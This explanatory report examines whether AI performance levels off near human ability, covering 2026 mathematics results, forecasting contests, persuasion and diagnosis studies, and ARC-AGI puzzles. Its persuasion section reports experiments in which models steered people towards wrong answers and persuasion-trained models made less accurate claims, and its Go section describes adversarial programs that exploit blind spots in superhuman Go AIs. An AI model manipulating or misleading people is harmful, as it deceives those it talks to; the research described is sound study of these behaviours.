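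The survey's other examples are weaker. In a study of 304 difficult medical cases, an AI system diagnosed at least 80% correctly, compared with an average of 20% for physicians. But the physicians were generalists who weren't allowed to use search engines or consult colleagues. On GDPval, a set of work assignments from 44 occupations, professionals judged the best 2025 model's work to be as good as or better than an expert's just under half the time. Margondai and colleagues note that companies evaluated their own systems in many of these studies.

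The figure of one to two years probably makes AI progress look faster than it is across all tasks. It is based only on tasks where AI has already reached expert level, and researchers tend to build benchmarks that are slightly too hard for current models. A benchmark on which AI made no progress for ten years wouldn't be in the sample.

The best people also perform above expert level. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that AI has matched or exceeded people on some types of task, but its human baselines are the reference scores each benchmark's creators published. Even an Olympiad gold medal falls short of the best human performance, since in most years at least one contestant gets all 42 points. So these results show that AI can easily surpass the typical expert, but they are weaker evidence that it can surpass the best people.

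Margondai and colleagues also list five advantages that people still have:

| Human advantage | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Reliability on long tasks | The best agents completed about 30% of tasks in a simulated software company |
| Solving new kinds of problem | When the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles came out in 2025, leading models scored under 5%, while 62% of human attempts succeeded |
| Knowing when they might be wrong | Models usually said they were 80% to 100% confident, however accurate they were |
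| Learning from little data | Children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age 13, while models train on at least a thousand times as many |
| Physical action | Robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks |

Most of this evidence is from 2023 to 2025, and the researchers say that several gaps narrowed or closed while they were writing. METR's November results, for instance, include software tasks that take a person about a week. The list also mixes two kinds of advantage. Needing more data makes learning less efficient but doesn't prevent a model from eventually outperforming people, whereas a robot that drops the dishes has failed at the task. None of the five advantages is evidence that progress has stopped.

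### Mathematics beyond the best human level

Unsolved mathematical problems are a good test of whether AI can go beyond the best people, because nobody could have put the answers in the training data. But solving one doesn't prove that a system is superhuman, since mathematicians regularly solve open problems. The most informative problems are those that many of the best mathematicians have tried and failed to solve for decades.

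AI helped solve several of these in 2026. In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about functions that use only addition and multiplication to turn one list of numbers into another. It held that if such a function passes a certain test for being reversible near every point, another function of the same kind can reverse it everywhere. Alpöge's example passes the test but can't be reversed.

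Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They note that Alpöge credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work that led to the answer. The mathematician Terence Tao observed in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that the example is very quick to check but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

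In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations for fluid flow. Human mathematicians were not far behind. Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster had described his own progress with Alpöge only hours earlier, building on a research programme that two other mathematicians had started. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's, according to Williams.

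On the same day, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Torres (2026) explains in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge published no version for people to read because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Faulty marking is hardly a concern here. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers confirmed that the code proves the right statement by comparing its statement with one that experts had already vetted. They then ran the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages. Two of those checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept a false argument, provided standard set theory is sound.

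Alpöge guided Claude for months, so the 377 results that OpenAI released in October are better evidence of what a model can do alone. According to a *Quanta Magazine* article that Torres summarises, most of them came from a single prompt. However, a list of successes doesn't show how many problems the model failed to solve.

The Riemann hypothesis also shows why a failed attempt shouldn't be treated as a limit. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove it but had found a new result on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the hypothesis itself was no closer to being solved, but a proof appeared three months later.

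These results, together with those in chess and Go, show that AI has no general ceiling at human level. AI can help solve problems that the best people couldn't, even though language models begin by imitating human text. Someone who thinks AI and humans share a ceiling could still argue that progress will slow near human level on most other tasks, because most human work lacks the clear results of games and formal proofs.

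### Solving problems and understanding them

Even in mathematics, finding a proof is only part of the work. In September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that companies are harming mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks.

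In the past, solving a famous problem was a reliable sign of new insight, because no one could find the solution without it. Other mathematicians then simplified the argument until students could learn it from a textbook. AI has weakened the connection between solving a problem and having insight into it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis convinced people that the hypothesis is true before anyone understood why.

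Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that understanding is what matters, but argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians already accept some human proofs too long for any one person to absorb, and Nguyen expects groups of people to interpret AI's proofs in the same way.

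The medallists argue that the number of problems solved doesn't measure AI's ability to explain mathematics. That isn't evidence that this ability has a ceiling, at human level or anywhere else. One way to measure it would be to have students learn the same theorem from an explanation by either AI or a mathematician, without knowing which, and then see who could use it to solve new problems. Until someone runs tests like this, we will know much more about how AI compares with people at proving theorems than at explaining them.

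### A record that stopped rising

AI may have reached a real limit in the search for unusual elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rank is the number of independent solutions, with x and y both fractions, that mathematicians need to generate all the others. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and nobody knows whether there is a highest possible rank.

The Harvard mathematician Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006. The record stood for 18 years, until he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29. In August 2026, Alpöge and Ava Howell, an engineer, announced curves of rank at least 30 and 31. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Claude beat the record in days. Other searchers, many of them using AI, have since raised the record to 32.

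All these new curves come from a technique Elkies developed in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. The technique had therefore not reached its limit during the long plateau. Much of the recent progress seems to have come from searching harder, as we would expect if a score had flattened for lack of effort.

The new plateau at 32 looks different. Samuel Li, one of the leading searchers, estimates that he and others have checked about ten billion billion curves, and only three of rank at least 32 have turned up. Li has also found several new surfaces that, like the one Elkies used, are good sources of high-rank curves, so more records may follow. But Blair Butler, who helped find one of the three curves, thinks that settling whether ranks have a maximum would take a "genuine new idea", and his collaborator Lewis Combes sees no hint that any person or AI has one.

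AI and people are stuck at about the same point on this question. The idea that they share a ceiling can therefore be right about a particular task even though it's wrong as a general rule. It could also become wrong about this question within months, as the Riemann hypothesis showed.

### Weaknesses of superhuman Go programs

A system can be far better than people on average and still have weaknesses that people can exploit. The best-known example is KataGo, an open-source Go program that is much stronger than any professional.

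In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program specifically to defeat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings without playing Go well in general. Its most successful strategy was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surround the ring from outside. KataGo didn't respond to the danger until it was too late to save the ring, and the loss of so many stones usually decided the game.

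The strategy also worked against other superhuman Go programs, and it was simple enough for people to learn. Human experts used it to beat the programs consistently without computer help.

An obvious remedy is to train the program on games it lost in this way. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this and other repairs in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). They tried training on positions that people had constructed to include the trap, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers could still beat every version. These results are two years old, so newer programs may be harder to exploit.

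Elo ratings are bad at revealing this kind of weakness, because they average over games against opponents who mostly play normally. A program can keep gaining rating points for years without facing anyone who tries a strategy it can't handle. To find such weaknesses, researchers need opponents whose only aim is to make the program fail.

The weakness fits the view that AI's limits follow a different pattern from human limits, since strong human players would rarely miss the danger to such a large group. People have blind spots too, but a professional who lost to this trick would look out for it in the next game, while a program that doesn't learn between games will stay vulnerable to it until someone retrains it.

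## Separating the limits of the solver from the limits of the task

Scores can also flatten because nobody could do better. A statistician and a small child will both guess about half of all fair coin flips correctly, and so will any future AI. If AI levels off near the best human level on a task like this, it is because the task limits both. The shared limit is little evidence of whether AI and people think alike, or of how AI will do on other tasks.

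A task can have a ceiling on performance because its outcomes are partly random, or because they depend on differences too small for anyone to measure well enough. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that even a system with unlimited intelligence would face ceilings in some areas, such as predicting the behaviour of a human brain. In other cases the missing information exists but the solver can't get it. For example, someone forecasting a war usually can't read the generals' plans.

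### The best possible forecast

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting, makes this kind of limit easy to calculate. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

Suppose 30% of a set of events will happen and nobody can tell in advance which ones. If p is the true probability and q is the forecast, the average score is:

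p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The second term is the forecaster's error, which is zero when q equals p. The first term doesn't depend on the forecast. Here it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, the best average score anyone can expect.

| Forecast for every event | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.22 |
| 30% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.70 |

Someone who knows nothing and always says 50% scores 0.25, only 0.04 worse than a perfect forecast. On questions like these, an excellent forecaster will score only slightly better than a mediocre one.

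The limit of 0.21 holds only if forecasters can't tell the events apart. Suppose someone discovers a clue that splits the events into two equal groups, and 10% of the events happen in one group and 50% in the other. The best scores for the two groups are 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.17, so the old limit applied only to forecasters without the clue.

Limits of this kind can also distort comparisons of errors. Without the clue, two perfect forecasters would both say 30% every time and score badly on exactly the events that happened. They would seem to share all their errors, even if one had studied history and the other had only counted past cases. Shared errors are therefore evidence of similar thinking only on questions where a better answer was possible.

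### Narayanan and Kapoor's claim

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the idea of a task's limit to argue for something close to the shared-ceiling picture. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that machines far outperform people at chess, which they attribute to human slowness. But they think that in many other areas, chance makes a large share of errors unavoidable and people are already close to the limit.

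In an interview with the digital rights group EFF, Narayanan gave two reasons why AI won't become much better than professionals at the vast majority of tasks. The first is missing knowledge: he said doctors are limited by how little medical research has discovered about the body, not by slow thinking. The second is that people have already reached the ceiling of performance. It isn't clear what it would mean to write much better than good writers do, and he doesn't think any "magic piece of text" could persuade people of something they never wanted to believe.

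In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor make two predictions that could prove this wrong if they fail. The first is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. The second is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. A clear and lasting AI lead at either task would refute that prediction, but a tie wouldn't.

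*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that many limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so AI can't overcome them by improving its own design. The paper doesn't claim that AI progress will stop.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, objects that people can't tell how random the world is from their own failures. Its example is predicting protein shapes, where human methods got stuck at about 40% accuracy and DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. Speed doesn't explain that improvement, and people would have been wrong to take their own plateau for the limit of the task. But the example doesn't tell us much about forecasting, because a protein's shape is a stable fact that someone can measure, while an election hasn't happened yet.

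### How AI forecasters compare with people

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. As Epoch AI explains, its questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have seen the answers in training. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, warns that earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters hadn't ruled out leaked answers or statistical noise.

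Some of the questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Others are generated automatically from databases of things like share prices and armed conflicts. The database questions suit AI well because they require looking up a long data series and working out how often something happens, which is tedious for a person. Market questions are more often about one-off events.

The gap between AI models and superforecasters has narrowed quickly. In late 2025, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best model it evaluated, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, where lower is better, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute projected parity for late 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported that superforecasters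 still led on market questions in April 2026, by 80.3 to 75.8 on a scale where higher is better. AI matched them on database questions in May.

Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The best system, built by the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

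The human baseline in this comparison is weak. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that AI is being compared with people who stopped competing two years ago. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but the institute itself accepts that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

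In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) points out another problem with market questions. Forecasters receive the market's current price, which is already a good forecast. Of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August, 442 scored worse than that price. If all 527 had been exactly as good as the price, about 26 would have passed an ordinary 5% test by luck, so Dominus corrected for the number of tests and found that none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. Two forecasters who stay near the same price will get similar scores, whatever their ability, so some of the parity may come from the price both were given.

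The forecasting platform Metaculus has a better human baseline, because its professionals answer new questions at the same time as the bots. The table gives the average score per question of a team of the best bots against a team of professionals, where zero would be a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score | Did the professionals win by a statistically significant margin? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
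| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The p-value was 0.935, which means that a gap at least this large would occur 93.5% of the time if the teams were equally good. The teams may still differ, because a gap of 0.26 points with that p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so either team could really be about six points better. The data does rule out a gap as large as the one in 2025.

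The best human forecasters still have an edge over bots. When Wilson ranked people and bots individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people.

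The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional forecasting questions. He thinks the next challenge is to find out how well this performance carries over to other kinds of question, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction has held so far. But results in 2026 would look the same whether AI is about to stop at the limit of the task or about to pass people. Another year or two of results should help show which is happening, as long as the human teams keep taking part.

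### How much better a forecaster could be

Daniel Reeves expects AI to become only slightly better than people at forecasting. In a 2010 study of American football, baseball and film revenues, he and his colleagues found that prediction markets were only 3% to 6% more accurate than very simple statistical models. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he compares most forecasting to predicting next month's weather. A game between two top teams is roughly a coin flip, so even a very clever forecaster can't predict it much better than chance.

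Alexander replies in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports leagues deliberately make games unpredictable, for example by capping salaries to keep teams evenly matched. A constant forecast of 50% always gets a Brier score of 0.25. Prediction markets in the sports data improve on that by only 0.04, to about 0.21, while Metaculus professionals, who mostly answer geopolitical questions, improve on it by 0.13, to about 0.12. People therefore already forecast geopolitical questions much better than a limit inferred from sports would allow.

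This shows that the sports limit doesn't apply to geopolitics, but it doesn't show where the limit for geopolitics is. Alexander tries to estimate that limit with a scale on which professional forecasters score 35 and a perfect forecaster would score 100. Samotsvety, a team of unusually good forecasters, scores somewhere between 40 and 50. He then asks how high AI would score if its lead over the best people were as large as some earlier advance.

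| Advance that AI's lead would match | Highest score for AI | Forecast for an event that will happen, if the market says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| From a simple model to a prediction market | 56 | 54% |
| From earlier top forecasters to Samotsvety | 65 | 56% |
| From the best human chess players to chess programs | 85 | 62% |

These are analogies, and Alexander admits he guessed some of the numbers. He puts the chance that AI will far surpass top human forecasters at about 70%. Samotsvety's record is more useful because it comes from real forecasts. If one human team can consistently beat professionals, the professionals weren't at the limit of the task. The higher figure for Samotsvety, however, relies on the team's own account.

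Reeves expects AI to become wildly superhuman at most things except forecasting. He thinks a tie in forecasting would no more show that AI won't matter much than would AI's failure to beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. So even if AI never outperforms people at forecasting, Narayanan and Kapoor would still need separate evidence that people are near the limit in medicine, law or research.

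### Persuasion

Their other prediction is harder to test, because researchers can't ethically try to talk people into seriously harming themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise earlier experiments for making it too easy to give in. In some, participants only had to say they believed a claim. In others, they gave a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without pressure.

The reply to their essay considers the prediction close to being falsified and cites *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 900 participants. People debated a social or political question online with either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received personal details about the person they were debating, such as age and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, it was more persuasive than human opponents in 64.4% of the debates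 where the two were not equally persuasive. Without the details, the researchers found no clear difference between GPT-4 and people.

That is a substantial advantage over ordinary people in a short debate, but the prediction was about trained people, and people lose nothing by changing an opinion in a survey. The reply also mentions suicides linked to chatbots. Those cases are a serious concern, but we can't use them to compare chatbots with people, because nobody knows what effect a person would have had in the same conversations.

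*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the prediction. Participants took a quiz for money while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. Participants followed Claude's advice about 7.6 percentage points more often than the human persuaders' advice, and lost money when Claude steered them towards wrong answers. They acted against their interests, but only because Claude had misled them about the facts. Persuading someone who understands what they stand to lose is probably much harder.

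If persuasion has a limit near human level, increasing model size should improve persuasion less and less. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found this pattern in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025). They showed 25,982 people messages on ten American political issues, written by 24 models of very different sizes. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Most of the larger models' advantage seemed to come from staying coherent and on topic, which the best models already did almost every time.

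But size is only one way to improve a model. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models in conversations with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. So the plateau in the first study was a limit on what size alone could add to a single written message, and models could still become more persuasive in other ways. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

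None of these experiments compares AI with professional salespeople or campaigners at getting people to do something they know is bad for them. Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about that, but the evidence supports them less on persuasion than on forecasting.

### Diagnosis

Medicine is a good test of Narayanan's argument from missing knowledge. If doctors were held back mainly by what medical research hasn't discovered, an AI with the same medical knowledge shouldn't do much better on the same cases.

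In a study published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, Microsoft compared its system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before deciding on a diagnosis, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36%, with reference materials |
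| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians were far from the limit of the task on these cases. The information needed for a correct diagnosis was available in at least 83% of the hard cases, but most physicians didn't find it or didn't recognise what it meant. The result on typical cases matters more for Narayanan's argument, since nobody expects a generalist to know every rare disease in a medical journal.

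This doesn't mean that AI has passed the best human level. Specialists would presumably have done better than generalists in their own fields. Doctors had also already solved all of the hard cases, which is why the diagnoses are known, though they probably had more time and help than the physicians in the study.

The simulation probably also makes the task's limit look higher than it is in a hospital. Real patients forget symptoms or describe them badly, and some have illnesses that nobody ever identifies. A set of cases with known answers leaves those patients out. AI and doctors might both score much lower on all of a hospital's patients, and missing knowledge could explain more of their failures there. For cases that medicine can solve, though, Microsoft's results are strong evidence that doctors are not already about as good as anyone could be.

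### Estimating a task's limit

Researchers can rarely calculate a task's limit directly, but they can look for signs that scores could still improve. One method is to combine many solvers. Suppose several forecasters predict the events with a 30% chance. Each forecast is typically 10 percentage points off, in a random direction, and the researcher averages them. The random errors increasingly cancel out:

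| Forecasts averaged | Brier score, random errors only | Brier score if everyone is also 10 points too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.220 | 0.230 |
| 4 | 0.213 | 0.223 |
| 16 | 0.211 | 0.221 |
| Very many | 0.210 | 0.220 |

In the middle column, the score levels off at the true limit, so a researcher could estimate the limit without knowing the probability. In the last column, the curve has exactly the same shape but levels off at 0.220, because averaging can't remove an error that all the solvers share. It therefore helps to combine solvers that are likely to make different mistakes, such as people and AI systems.

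Adding weak solvers can also make the result worse. In the summer Metaculus contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, while the ten best bots scored −0.26. Someone who had tested only the larger team might have concluded that bots were still far behind.

Another method is to give solvers more information or time. A researcher could let some forecasters interview regional experts, or give physicians complete records and a week to think. If scores rise, the test conditions caused the earlier plateau. If they don't, the remaining errors are more likely to be unavoidable, at least for anyone using similar methods. The comparison can also show whether AI and people need different things. For example, a person may benefit most from more time and a model from better information.

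Neither method works well when success depends on beating rivals. In his conversation with Cotra, Narayanan gives the example of running a company. If one copy of an AI is good at it, every competitor can use another copy, and none of them has an edge. Market shares would stay the same on average however good the AI became. A researcher would have to compare the AI with a rival that doesn't improve, such as a company run without AI.

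Even a careful test gives only a provisional answer. If someone achieves a score, the limit is at least that good, but no number of failures can prove that nothing better is possible. A new solver may notice a clue that all the others missed, as in the example where the estimated limit fell from 0.21 to 0.17. For dice and radioactive atoms, physics supplies the probabilities, so anyone can work out the best possible forecast in advance, but there is no such theory for elections.

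## Following tasks that people find easy and AI finds hard

Tasks that people find easy are the clearest test of whether AI's limits follow a different pattern from human limits. When nearly everyone can do a task, a low AI score can't be due to the limits of the task, because people have shown that a high score is possible. If an AI fails at such a task but performs at expert level on tasks that people find much harder, its order of difficulty differs from the human one.

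Benchmarks of these tasks can also mislead, because researchers often choose questions that current models get wrong, as Kelly and colleagues did for their exam. Suppose a researcher writes 1,000 easy questions. A model can't answer 10 of them at all, and it gets each of the others wrong 4% of the time. In a single try it misses about 50, and the researcher publishes those 50 as a benchmark, on which the model starts at 0%. If the researcher runs the same model again, it will score about 77%, because it can usually answer about 40 of the 50. Its accuracy on all 1,000 questions is still about 95%. Choosing questions this way therefore exaggerates both the weakness and how fast AI overcomes it.

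It's better to choose tasks because people can do them, regardless of how well models do on them. The ARC-AGI puzzles come fairly close to this, and their results go back to 2020.

### The puzzles and the people who tried them

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, rather than how much it already knows. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every enclosed area with yellow. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or specialist knowledge, only ideas that children typically have before the age of four, such as objects and simple counting.

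Version 2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but the solver often has to combine several rules or apply them in sequence. Version 3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a handful of possible actions, but gets no instructions and has to work out what each action does and what counts as winning, then get through increasingly difficult levels.

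The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, says that people can solve 100% of the puzzles in versions 2 and 3, but this doesn't mean a typical person can solve them all. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. If only one person in five could finish a certain game, the chance that at least two of ten testers would finish it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ = 62%, so the game would probably be kept. Six or more testers finished many of the games, but a person who played all of them would presumably fail some.

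For version 1, the human level depends heavily on who took the test. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, while the baseline that Morris and colleagues used put the average for people in general at 64.2%. Version 2 is also harder for people than version 1. They need about 300 seconds on average for each puzzle, up from about 30, and 38% of human attempts failed. The common-scale picture would therefore predict part of the collapse in AI scores on version 2.

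### Three versions, three starts near zero

The figures for version 1 come from Chollet, as quoted by Willison (2024). The later scores on version 2 come from IntuitionLabs' *GPT-5.2 & ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which its publisher has since updated. The main sources for version 3 are ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), which reports the results the foundation released on 4 December.

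| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% on average; 97% and 98% for two testers | 62% of attempts succeeded | At least two of ten finished each game |
| Early AI scores | 0% (GPT-3, 2020), 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | Under 5% (2025) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) |
| Later AI scores | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) | About 54% (December 2025), 98% (April 2026) | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026), 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026) |
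| Time from release to the first score above 85% | About five years | About a year | About six months |

AI can now do the puzzles that revealed each of these gaps. Developers had somewhat longer than six months with version 3, though, because the foundation had released three of its games as a preview in July 2025.

AI's solutions have been expensive. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, notes that o3 cost $6,677 to run on 400 public puzzles. Dividing the total cost by the number of puzzles or games gives these figures:

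| System | Test | Score | Cost per puzzle or game |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, cheaper setting | Version 1 | 82.8% | $17 |
| NVARC, winner of the 2025 contest | Version 2 | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Version 2 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with extra software from the company Poetiq | Version 2 | 54% | $31 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's own way of managing memory | Version 3 | 99.9% | About $340 |

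The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each game they finished, so Astra cost roughly 20 times as much as a successful person. An employer would care about the higher price, but it isn't a limit on what AI can do, and AI prices tend to fall quickly.

### How much came from practice

A high score on version 1 or 2 doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become good at learning new rules, because developers can train for the puzzles. OpenAI trained o3 on the public practice set for version 1. The foundation says a company could go much further by having a model invent similar puzzles and solve them, checking the solutions with a program, and training the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of these puzzles, few of the hidden ones would be unfamiliar to the model.

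The foundation believes that something like this has happened, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC-AGI or colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours the puzzles use for those numbers. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC-AGI puzzles in training, but it doesn't show how much that contributed to the score.

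Very small networks are a clearer warning that a system can do fairly well on the puzzles with very little general ability. These networks can't write an email or add up a bill. Chollet and colleagues describe one with only 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) that scored 45% on version 1 and 8% on version 2. Another, with 76,000 parameters, had no training before it saw a puzzle. It adjusted itself to each puzzle separately and solved 20% of one set from version 1. By December 2026, according to Faisal, a 76-million-parameter network trained from scratch had reached 35.69% on version 2. Language models typically have thousands of times as many parameters, and the best of them had scored under 5% when version 2 came out.

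The foundation designed version 3 to make targeted training less useful. Only 25 of its 135 games are public, and the private ones are harder and deliberately different from them. The official ranking also excludes systems built specially for the games. But the foundation can't see what companies train their models on, so some of Astra's improvement could still come from practice on similar games.

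The annual contest allows systems built for the puzzles, so it gives some idea of what special preparation can achieve. In the preview contest in 2025, a small network that learned which actions would change the screen won with 12.58%, while leading general models scored under 1% at the launch seven months later. The games were different, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. By December 2026, the best contest score on version 3 was 72.56%. That was well below Astra's score, but contestants had to work offline with limited hardware.

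*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a leading contest system that did no training on the test games. A language model tests guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of actions, then writes what it has confirmed or ruled out to files it can consult later. The system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 and 87.22 on the one for ARC-AGI-2. Frieder attributes these results to many separate choices in design and training. The system still has to learn each new game while playing it, which is the skill the games are supposed to measure.

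### A test of learning or a test of memory

Version 3 measures how efficiently a player learns, not just whether it wins. If people typically need h actions to finish a level and the AI needs a, the AI's score for that level is:

score = (h / a)²

An AI that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. The foundation caps the score for each level slightly above 100% and gives later levels more weight. It also stops an AI that uses five times as many actions as people typically do, when its score would be only 4% anyway. In a game with five levels, an AI that finishes only the easy first level, as efficiently as people, scores 6.7%. Models scored 0.1% to 0.5% at launch, so they rarely did even that.

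Part of the problem was memory. In the foundation's standard set-up, a model carries its written replies and notes from one turn to the next but loses the hidden reasoning behind them, a bit like a person who remembers earlier turns only through their own notes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports results for GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings that let it keep its reasoning and compress a long history instead of losing it. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the standard set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with both settings on.

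The foundation now reports results for both set-ups:

| Model | Standard set-up | With the company's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The best standard score is 81.2%, by Claude Fable 5.2. The foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up, which also makes companies easier to compare. The other column seems fairer for comparing AI with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. Chollet told The Decoder that it is acceptable for companies to use different settings as long as they report the settings and the cost.

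Memory doesn't explain the whole improvement. With much the same features switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September. Software from Duke University had also raised the score of an older model, Opus 4.6, from 0% to 97.1% in one game, but left it at 0% in another.

Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, the foundation had expected that even an AI that could finish the games would need many more actions than people, because it would have to explore more. The foundation now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model that understands a game plays it about as efficiently as a person.

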